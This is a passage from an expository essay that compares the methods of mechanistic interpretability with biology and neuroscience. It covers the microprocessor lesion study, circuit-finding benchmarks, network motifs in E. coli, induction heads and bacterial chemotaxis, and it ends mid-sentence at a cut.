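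The biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape, size and colour. They remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and see which damage stops the music. One researcher finds a vital wire that leads to a long extendable object, and names the object the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the objects a radio needs. (They are presumably antennas for different wavebands, but nobody in the story works this out.)

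Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part, every connection and what happens when each part is removed. They can repair a radio in which one part has burnt out, because that part looks and smells different from its counterpart in a working radio. The catalogue helps little if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because a part's appearance and connections don't show how it is set.

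A trained repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik thought biologists would fail because their language was too imprecise. They drew a favourite protein with arrows to everything around it, and wrote vaguely that a "balance" between proteins "appears to control" whether a cell survives. Engineers draw circuit diagrams by fixed rules, so they all read a diagram the same way and can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. The diagram also gives quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, so an engineer can calculate what the device should do. Lazebnik wanted a similarly formal, quantitative language for biology. He expected it to show biologists what to measure, because a mismatch between calculated and measured values suggests that something is missing.

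Lazebnik's complaint didn't apply to all of biology. Ackers and colleagues had calculated the behaviour of lambda's switch twenty years earlier, but they were working from a theory of binding. The repairman likewise knows what antennas and amplifiers are for. The biologists would not have learned from better notation alone that they were arguing about two antennas, so they may have lacked a theory as much as a language. The story is also not evidence, because Lazebnik made up the biologists' failure.

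### A chip as a laboratory animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real test of methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment and can run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of an animal and simulated ten seconds of each.

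They could judge the results against what computer science students learn about how a processor works. A processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and turns on the parts that carry it out. These include registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what happens when part of a brain is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on, then checking whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

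| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors in the second row take part in simple operations, such as addition, and one game happens to depend on them while it starts up. A neuroscientist might wrongly infer from that row that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

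Neuroscientists also plot a neuron's tuning curve, which shows how often it fires as a stimulus changes. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and plotted the rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors appeared strongly tuned to brightness. But none of the five transistors shown in the paper is directly involved in setting brightness, and their tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

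Finally, they recorded all the transistors together and looked for a few patterns that would summarise the activity. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activity $X$ as a product,

$$X \approx WH.$$

If each row of $X$ is a transistor and each column is a moment, $W$ gives each transistor's share in each pattern and $H$ gives the strength of each pattern over time. No entry can be negative. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. They compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who found them would still not know that the chip carries out instructions. Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's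 activations in much the same way.

Other analyses were only partly correct. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation.

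Most of these results described the recordings accurately but didn't explain how the chip works, because they didn't identify the operation that any part performs or how the operations combine to run a program. The researchers already had complete data, so more would not have helped. Even the simulation, which predicts every state of the chip, does not divide it into registers and adders.

### Was the chip a fair test?

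Jonas and Kording warned against generalising from processors to brains. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel, and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor. They therefore saw little reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains. Their argument is a good answer to the view that neuroscience mainly lacks data, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the methods, since a method can fail on one kind of system and suit another.

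The search for parts specific to one game was especially unlikely to succeed on a processor, which runs whatever program it is given. The instructions that make Donkey Kong different from Pitfall are in the game's memory, not in the chip. Brains and neural networks have no separate program like this, and a network's weights contain what it has learned. Disabling part of a network can therefore affect one skill more than others, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they silenced a neuron that responds to French text.

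Better experiments would also have helped. A game uses many operations at once, and nobody was playing these games. If the chip had done the same sum repeatedly, disabling transistors might have revealed the adder. Jonas and Kording agree, and add that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Neuroscientists can rarely make an animal perform a single computation, but interpretability researchers can give a model any input they like. The study is therefore strong evidence that complete data and standard analyses are not enough without ideas about what the parts might compute. The textbook explanation of the chip still explains it by its parts, at several levels, so the study is not evidence against that approach.

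### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers discovered how the modular-addition network works only after training it. To test a method of analysis, they need a network whose algorithm they know in advance. Tracr, a tool DeepMind researchers released in 2023, provides one by computing a transformer's weights from a program, without training. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose commands correspond to operations a transformer can perform.

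Compiled weights look quite unlike trained ones, so a method that works on compiled networks might fail on trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of test networks, was designed to reduce this problem. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how a second transformer is trained to perform the same computation as the compiled one, using the same circuit. During training, researchers swap activations between inputs, as in tests of causal abstraction, and adjust the weights until each swap has the effect expected from the program. The new network has a known circuit and more natural weights. The paper applied this procedure to 30 more candidates, but only 8 passed its checks.

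*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three circuit-finding methods on 16 InterpBench networks. Missed connections made up between 72 and 81 per cent of the methods' errors, and wrongly included connections made up the rest. At least in networks like these, a circuit found by one of these methods is therefore more likely to be incomplete than to contain spurious parts, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour.

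These tests assume that success on a small, hand-designed algorithm predicts success on what a language model learns by itself. They also mostly check whether a method finds the right components, but Jonas and Kording regarded knowing where a function is located as barely the start of understanding it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test the next step, explaining what each component does.

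### Scoring methods without an answer sheet

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to the much larger Llama 3.1. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour. The researchers keep the circuit $C$ running and replace every activation outside it with the value from an altered input that has a different answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

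$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the preference for the original answer over the altered one, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If these preferences are 3 for the full model, −3 with everything replaced and 1.5 for the circuit, then $f$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ for circuits of many sizes and summarise the results with two metrics. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$, so higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit can have an $f$ above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. This improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

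The benchmark also includes a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to identify indirect objects using a known circuit. Because the circuit is known, they could measure how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings averaged 0.44. A method that measures the exact effect of altering each connection scored only 0.28, although it was the best on the same task in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow. The method also tests connections one at a time, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, and this may not predict what happens when several change together.

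Later entries have improved the scores without producing a clear winner. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which averaging four methods gave the best CPR. The best CMD came from a team that discarded connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. None of the new entries has a reported score on the network with the known circuit.

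The choice of measure mattered even more in two papers from 2026. *Matryoshka attribution* reported gains of 46 to 343 per cent over the runner-up. *Slaying the Hydra* attributes that method's lead in CPR mostly to overshoot. It scores methods by 1 minus CMD, where 1 is perfect, and reports averages of about 0.76 for its own method and 0.08 for Matryoshka attribution across twelve combinations of model and task. These findings come from a competitor and still need an independent check, but the disagreement is partly about what a circuit is for. CPR suits someone looking for the parts that help a model answer correctly, while CMD suits someone who wants to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

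The benchmark's other track tests how well methods find a variable, such as the country a city belongs to, in a model's activations. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents did no better than individual neurons, and that distributed alignment search did best. Nonlinear versions of that search later raised average accuracy on the country variable in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can appear to find variables the model doesn't have, the problem Sutter and colleagues had identified.

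### Several circuits for one behaviour

A benchmark with a single right answer assumes that there is one. Consider a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. It has four neurons,

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1),$$

and answers "different" if $h_1+h_2+h_3-2h_4$ is more than ½. The sum is 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. With only $h_1$ and $h_2$, it is 1 or 0, so the network still gets every answer right. The same is true with only $h_3$ and $h_4$. One circuit checks whether either input exceeds the other, while the other circuit counts the ones, and each accounts for the behaviour completely. Removing single neurons would not resolve this. Without $h_4$ the network fails when both inputs are 1, but without both $h_3$ and $h_4$ it never fails.

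*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that this kind of ambiguity is common in small networks trained on logical functions. The networks were small enough to search the possible explanations exhaustively. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not remove the ambiguity, because several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit different parts of the network.

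This result depends on what counts as a good explanation. Someone who looked at all four neurons in the example would see that the network does both computations and adds the results. The ambiguity arises because circuit-finding methods select a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could adopt stricter standards, or accept several explanations if all of them help to predict and control the network. The second option seems reasonable for inputs like those already tested, but two circuits that give the same outputs on those inputs may give different outputs on new ones.

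### When the search is too hard

Finding even one good circuit can be difficult. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$, or about $2\times10^{43}$, ways to choose which of them belong to a circuit. Good algorithms can often avoid trying every possibility. But Adolfi and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that, for many versions of the problem, no algorithm can be fast on every network if widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. Many of these versions remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

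The proofs cover the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. Trained networks may be much easier to analyze than the worst case, and Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less demanding questions have fast solutions. Still, nobody can currently guarantee that a fast method has found the smallest circuit in a large model, and better access to the model would not change that.

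### Rules for inferring a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose rules to stop researchers from claiming more than their results support. They base the rules on mistakes that neuroscientists made and later corrected. Researchers should always ask how much a finding depends on the way they measured it. They should also:

- Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. If a single neuron looks important, they should check whether the information survives in the rest of the population without it.
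- Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. A pattern can reveal a variable that has no influence on behaviour.
- Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. Damage to a part may disrupt a behaviour, or other parts may compensate, and neither result identifies what the part computes.
- Find out how the roles depend on one another.
- Check what stays the same across training runs and tasks, and change the unit of explanation if something else proves more stable.

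An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth rule. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons in both halves of a brain region predicts that movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Researchers needed both results to conclude that each half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

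These rules can help researchers recognize a premature claim, but not find a better one. They would have kept researchers from claiming to have found a Donkey Kong transistor, but would not have led them to the adder. Hu and colleagues have not tried the rules on a system whose workings are already known. One test would be to give InterpBench networks to two groups of researchers, have only one group follow the rules, and see which group explains more of the networks correctly.

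## Recurring wiring patterns in gene networks and in trained models

Biologists needed decades to explain lambda's switch, and *E. coli* controls hundreds of other genes. If a few wiring patterns recurred, biologists could work out once what each pattern does and recognise it elsewhere, as Lazebnik's engineers recognise an amplifier. In 2002, Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute proposed that gene networks are built this way and called the patterns network motifs. Interpretability researchers borrowed the idea. They also hope that separately trained models contain the same parts, so that explaining one model would help to explain the next.

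### Counting small patterns

A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (2002), Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues collected 577 known interactions among 424 operons. Each interaction runs from an operon that encodes a transcription factor (a protein that binds to DNA and turns genes up or down) to an operon that the factor controls.

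Three linked operons can be wired in 13 ways, leaving aside operons that regulate themselves. A computer goes through every linked set of three and counts how often each pattern appears. The raw count means little, because a factor that controls a hundred operons will take part in many patterns by chance. So the researchers compare it with counts from networks in which every operon keeps its number of incoming and outgoing links but the partners are random. One way to make such a network is to pick two links, $X_1 \to Y_1$ and $X_2 \to Y_2$, replace them with $X_1 \to Y_2$ and $X_2 \to Y_1$, and repeat this many times. The excess is then

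$$Z = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - \bar{N}_{\text{random}}}{\text{SD}_{\text{random}}},$$

where $\bar{N}_{\text{random}}$ and $\text{SD}_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation over the randomised networks.

The *feed-forward loop* was the only pattern of three operons that stood out in *E. coli*. In this loop, a factor X regulates a second factor Y, and both regulate a target Z. The loop is *coherent* if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its indirect effect through Y, and *incoherent* if the signs differ. *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) extended the method to other networks and to patterns of four, including the *bi-fan*, in which two factors both regulate the same two targets. The first two rows below come from Shen-Orr and colleagues and the rest from the later paper.

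| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomised count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | Coherent feed-forward loop | 34 | 4.4 ± 3 |
| *E. coli* genes | Incoherent feed-forward loop | 6 | 2.5 ± 2 |
| *E. coli* genes | All feed-forward loops | 40 | 7 ± 3 |
| *E. coli* genes | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 |
| Yeast genes | All feed-forward loops | 70 | 11 ± 4 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | All feed-forward loops | 125 | 90 ± 10 |

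Feed-forward loops exceed the number expected by chance by about 10 standard deviations in the *E. coli* gene network, but by only 3.7 in the worm's nervous system. In food webs, they are rarer than chance would predict. Milo and colleagues suggested that information-processing networks share motifs that energy-carrying networks lack. When testing four-node patterns, they also held the counts of three-node patterns fixed, so that a pattern would not qualify as a motif just because it contained a feed-forward loop.

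Biologists knew only part of the *E. coli* network, so Shen-Orr and colleagues tested whether errors in the data would change their result. The excess of recurring wiring patterns remained highly significant after they deleted or rearranged a quarter of the links at random.

### A delay in one direction

The excess suggested that the loop does something useful, and Shen-Orr and colleagues used a simple model to propose what. Suppose X and Y both activate Z, and the cell makes Z only when both are present, as in an AND gate. When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y at a constant rate, which we can set to 1, and loses it at a rate $a$ per molecule:

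$$\frac{dY}{dt} = 1 - aY, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{1}{a}\left(1 - e^{-at}\right).$$

Y rises towards a steady level of $1/a$. If Z needs half of that level, production of Z starts when $e^{-at} = \tfrac12$, so the delay is

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{a},$$

which is one half-life of Y. A higher threshold gives a longer delay. At 90 per cent of the steady level, it would be 3.3 half-lives.

Switching off has no such delay. When the signal ends, X becomes inactive, so the AND condition fails at once and the cell stops making Z even though plenty of Y is left. A simple chain in which X activates Y and Y activates Z would also start slowly, but it would stop slowly too because Y levels would have to fall first.

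The loop therefore does not respond to short signals. Suppose the bacteria divide every 30 minutes and lose Y only through dilution as they grow, giving it a 30-minute half-life. A 20-minute signal then produces no Z, while a one-hour signal produces Z for its last 30 minutes, long enough for Z to reach half its full level if it has the same half-life. The loop has no lasting memory, unlike the toggle switch built from two repressors.

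Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested the prediction on the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. X is the protein CRP, which becomes active when the small molecule cAMP builds up as glucose runs short. Y is the factor AraC, and Z is the operon for the digestive enzymes. The researchers measured the response with a fluorescent protein. After they added cAMP, the arabinose genes started about 20 minutes later than the lac operon, which responds to the same signal without this loop. After they removed cAMP, the arabinose genes responded with no extra delay. When bacteria move between growth conditions, stray pulses of cAMP last about as long as the delay in starting, so ignoring them could save the cell from making enzymes it does not need.

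The two operons in this comparison may differ in other ways. A later experiment tested the model more directly, using the genes for flagella, the whip-like filaments that bacteria swim with. These genes are in a feed-forward loop where either X or Y is nearly enough to turn them on, as in an OR gate, so the model predicts a delay when they turn off but not when they turn on. Kalir and colleagues found in 2005 that the genes stayed active for about an hour after the signal ended, and that deleting the middle gene removed the delay.

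### Choosing the random networks

Whether a pattern counts as a motif depends on the random networks used for comparison. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) illustrated this in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* with an invented network. They placed nodes on a grid and linked them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to be linked. Nothing in the network had a function, but by the standard test it had motifs found in the worm's nervous system. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A is probably close to C, so triangles are common. The test compares the network with versions in which nodes have swapped partners at random. Swapping removes the effect of distance, so the original seems to have too many triangles.

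Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science*, and Itzkovitz and Alon analysed networks of this kind in *Subgraphs and Network Motifs in Geometric Networks* (2005). Suppose distance determines which nodes are linked, and the direction of each link is random. A triangle's three links can point in eight ways, six of which form a feed-forward loop and two a cycle. Feed-forward loops should then outnumber cycles three to one, however quickly the chance of a link falls with distance. Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that distance alone does not account for the motifs in many real networks, including neuronal ones.

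This reply rules out one alternative baseline, but others remain. *Network motifs* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006) reports that a random model that accounted for physical separation made the bi-fan the most prevalent motif in *E. coli* and yeast. The 2002 counts established that the number of links per operon does not explain the pattern, but they could not show what does.

### The same wiring with different behaviour

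Ingram and colleagues asked whether a motif has a characteristic behaviour. They modelled the bi-fan with about 30 differential equations, covering the binding of factors to DNA and the production of RNA and protein. They then varied which links activate and which repress, and how the two factors combine. One version passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. In another, a target responded only when both factors were present, and in a third it responded to either. Examples from yeast included both activating and repressing links. Ingram and colleagues concluded that one can learn little about function from a wiring diagram without also measuring the strengths of the interactions.

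The arabinose and flagella genes both use a coherent feed-forward loop, but the loop delays switching on the arabinose genes and switching off the flagella genes. A biologist could not tell which delay to expect from the arrows in the wiring diagram alone.

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, argued that wiring does determine some broader properties of a network's behavior. They treated each gene as on or off and updated all the genes together by fixed rules. The feed-forward loop has 128 possible sets of rules, and under every one it ends in a single steady state wherever it starts. A three-gene cycle has 64 possible sets of rules. Some give it several end states, and it can also repeat forever with a period of 2, 3 or 6 steps. Across the 13 three-node wiring patterns, those with simpler dynamics tended to be more common in four real networks, two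 of them gene networks.

This is true, but it does not settle the dispute. Any network without cycles must settle into one state if its inputs stay constant, because nothing feeds back to disturb it. This holds for the bi-fan whether its gates are AND or OR. Ahnert and Fink can explain why a cell might avoid cycles, but Ingram and colleagues wanted to know what a particular motif does for the cell. Answering that still requires knowing the rules.

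Motifs also rarely work alone. In *E. coli*, most feed-forward loops and bi-fans share genes with others and merge into one large cluster. In *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018) noted that researchers had analysed many motifs in isolation but knew less about how they act together.

### Motifs without selection

Even if a motif is more common than expected by chance and does something useful, natural selection may not have favoured it for that use. Cordero and Hogeweg (2006), in *Feed-Forward Loop Circuits as a Side Effect of Genome Evolution*, simulated genomes in which genes and binding sites were duplicated, lost and mutated at random. Feed-forward loops accumulated without selection for their function. Duplication could contribute to this. If X regulates Y and both regulate Z, copying Z together with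 the DNA that controls it creates a second loop, because X and Y then regulate both copies.

Michael Lynch argued more generally in *The Evolution of Genetic Networks by Non-Adaptive Processes* (2007) that mutation and chance could produce many of the network features that biologists had taken for good design. A binding site is short, so mutations often create or destroy one, and many such changes spread through a population by chance. Lynch argued that anyone who claims a feature is an adaptation should first show that these processes are not enough to explain it.

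Conant and Wagner reported in 2003 that most examples of each motif in *E. coli* and yeast had arisen independently rather than being copied from one ancestral circuit, which they read as a sign of good design. But Lynch would also expect independent origins if mutation tends to produce the same patterns everywhere. Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, tried to separate the two explanations. Their model without selection produced many feed-forward loops and bi-fans, mainly because transcription factors with many targets tend to share some of them, but a substantial group of the real structures still looked adaptive.

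*A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (2024) classified the feed-forward loops in 122 published models of gene networks and compared the frequency of each type with what would be expected by chance. Motif counts were useful mainly for helping biologists choose which circuits to study. The best evidence that the arabinose loop filters out short signals is the experiment on living bacteria, and that evidence would be just as good if the loop were rare.

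### Motifs in an image model

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took the word "motif" from this work and applied it to InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. In one motif, *union over cases*, separate chains of neurons detect dogs' heads facing left and facing right. The two chains inhibit each other, and a later neuron combines them to respond to heads facing either way. In another motif, *equivariance*, a family of neurons detects the same feature at different angles. The weights of neurons that detect curves, for instance, look like rotated copies of one another.

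Olah and colleagues also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They found curve detectors in four image models with different designs. They suggested that if features recur generally, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. They presented the claim of recurrence as speculative, with only anecdotal evidence so far.

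Alon's group defined a motif by its pattern of arrows and then asked what it did. Olah and colleagues recognised their motifs partly from what they already knew the neurons responded to. The objection of Ingram and colleagues therefore does not apply to these motifs, whose description includes the function. But nobody specified the patterns in advance or calculated how many to expect by chance, the two steps that made the biological claim testable. A person searching a network with thousands of neurons will find some pairs of circuits that look alike.

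### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit in language models continues a sequence that has appeared before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Suppose a story mentions "Captain Okoro", and the word "Captain" comes up again a page later. The circuit predicts "Okoro" in two steps, each carried out by an attention head:

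- In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information from each word to the word after it. The position of "Okoro" now carries a record that the preceding word was "Captain".
- In a later layer, an *induction head* working at the second "Captain" looks for positions with that record. It finds "Okoro" and raises the probability that "Okoro" comes next.

An attention head weights each earlier position $j$ by scoring it against the current position $i$. Normally the score compares the tokens at $i$ and $j$. In an induction head, it compares the token at $i$ with the token at $j-1$, which a head in an earlier layer has copied to $j$. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two layers to do this. Induction heads don't depend on the tokens having appeared together in training, so researchers can identify them by giving a model a random string of tokens twice. During the repeat,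 an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that these heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much lower the prediction error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this difference grew abruptly early in training, when induction heads appeared. One-layer models showed no jump. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each position could mix its own token with the previous one, which makes the first step unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

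Removing the induction heads from small models also removed much of their in-context learning. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was mostly correlational.

More recent work has narrowed the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose activations encode the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of each word. In 12 language models, removing function vector heads impaired the ability to learn a task from a few examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function vector heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training. The two papers measured different things, and a head that copies names may well reduce prediction error late in a long text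 without helping a model work out a task. Still, the presence of induction heads in a large model does not mean that they explain how it learns from examples.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some induction heads copy single tokens and others copy the meaning of whole words. The token-copying heads are essential for repeating nonsense, while the others help translate words between languages. As with the bi-fan, similar wiring supports more than one behaviour.

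### How much recurs

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured how often single neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. The researchers recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same text. With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, a neuron will have a fairly good match by luck. So they also matched each neuron against random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and counted it as recurring only if its real matches were much better. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons passed. Most of these had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular letter or to a position in the text.

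The figure is low partly because it counts neurons. If models represent features as directions, two models could share every feature and still have few neurons in common. SAE latents recur more often than neurons, though the share varies greatly with the method and the model. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) found strong agreement at a coarser level, between embeddings, which are the lists of numbers models produce to represent whole texts. They learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing the same text in both. This is possible only if the two models arrange texts in similar ways.

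The same algorithm can also recur when different components carry it out. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities these circuits support appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared a transformer with Mamba, a language model without attention heads that updates a running summary of the text. Most SAE features in one model had a similar feature in the other. Mamba's induction circuit also resembled the transformer's, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its summary one position late.

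Components also recur across tasks within a single model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024) compared the circuits for two tasks in a larger version of GPT-2. One task was to identify indirect objects, and the other was to give the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the circuits were the same. The model answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, and some heads that helped with indirect objects were not functioning as they did in that task. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they did in the indirect-object circuit, accuracy on the colour questions rose to 93.7 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the overlap, because the researchers used what they had learned from one task to correct the model's errors on another.

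Lynch's question also applies to parts that recur across trained models. Models trained on similar text with similar architectures may develop the same parts because those parts are the best solution, or because training finds them easily. The networks that learned to combine rearrangements all solved the task, but their representations differed from one seed to the next. Why a part recurs may not matter for reusing an explanation, but it matters more for predicting whether the part will appear in a model with a new architecture or new training data.

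### Motif counts for neural networks

Researchers have occasionally applied the biologists' method to neural networks. *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (Zambra, Maritan and Testolin, 2020) examined motifs in small networks that start with every neuron linked to every neuron in the next layer. Both training and the method of choosing the initial weights affected which motifs appeared. Some of the motifs found in a trained network may therefore be left over from before training.

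Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for a large language model, and the method would need changes to work on one. In a standard transformer, every head can pass information directly to every head in a later layer. Any three heads in different layers therefore form a feed-forward loop, and GPT-2 small has 380,160 of these loops. Randomising the links while keeping each head's number of incoming and outgoing links would change nothing, because only one network has those numbers. An induction head, the previous-token head before it and any head in a third layer form such a loop, but so do three unrelated heads in different layers.

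A useful count of wiring patterns in a trained model would have to consider the strength of the links. It could include only links above some threshold, or only those in circuits researchers have already found, but the result would then depend on the threshold or the circuit-finding method. The count would also need a baseline. Researchers could compare it with the same network after shuffling the weights, to test whether the distribution of strong and weak links alone explains the pattern, or with an untrained network, to test whether the architecture does.

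Elhage and colleagues tested whether single links between attention heads in a two-layer model were stronger than expected by chance. They multiplied the matrix that describes what an earlier head writes by the matrix that determines where a later head attends, and measured the size of the product relative to the sizes of the two matrices. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs of heads barely interacted, but the previous-token head fed strongly into the induction heads. The test could be extended to patterns of three or four heads.

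## Systems biology's description of whole networks

Around 2000, many biologists turned from single genes to whole networks, and counting motifs was only one of their methods. New data prompted the shift. Researchers published the first complete genome of a free-living bacterium in 1995, that of *E. coli* in 1997, and drafts of the human genome in 2001. DNA microarrays, small slides carrying thousands of known DNA sequences, let them measure the activity of nearly all of an organism's genes in one experiment. They now had long lists of parts but little idea of what the parts did together, which was also Lazebnik's complaint in his essay on the radio. The new field became known as systems biology. Some practitioners wrote equations for a system whose parts they knew well, while others looked for patterns in the shape of entire networks.

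### Adaptation in a swimming bacterium

*E. coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally stops to tumble, which points it in a new direction. When it swims towards a higher concentration of an attractant, such as certain amino acids, it tumbles less often and so keeps going. It responds to changes in concentration, not to the concentration itself. If someone adds attractant evenly to the water, the bacteria tumble less at first and then return to their old rate, although the attractant is still there. Biologists call this return *adaptation*. It lets a bacterium detect a further rise against almost any background concentration. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a course chapter, compares it to the way eyes adjust when a person comes indoors.

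Biochemists had already identified the parts. Receptors on the cell surface send a signal that makes the bacterium tumble, and attractant makes the receptors less active. The enzyme CheR makes them more active by attaching small chemical tags (methyl groups), and the enzyme CheB removes the tags. Earlier models could produce exact adaptation only if the rates of these reactions were finely tuned, which seemed unlikely because the amount of each protein varies from cell to cell. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning.

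Suppose CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate $R$, and CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate $B$ times the receptors' activity $A$. The average methylation $m$ then follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = R - BA.$$

Methylation stops changing only when $A = R/B$. The attractant level does not appear in this expression, so activity returns to the same value whatever that level is. If CheB removed methyl groups from active and inactive receptors alike, the equation would be $dm/dt = R - Bm$. Methylation would then settle at the same value with or without attractant, and so would not compensate for the attractant's effect on activity. Exact adaptation therefore depends on CheB acting only on active receptors.

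Engineers call this integral feedback. The methylation level is in effect a running total of how far activity has been from its target, and it keeps changing until the gap closes. Cruise control holds a car's speed on a hill in a similar way.

The equation also shows which properties should vary from cell to cell. Suppose activity rises with methylation and falls with the attractant level $L$, so that $A = \alpha m - \beta L$. While $L$ stays constant,

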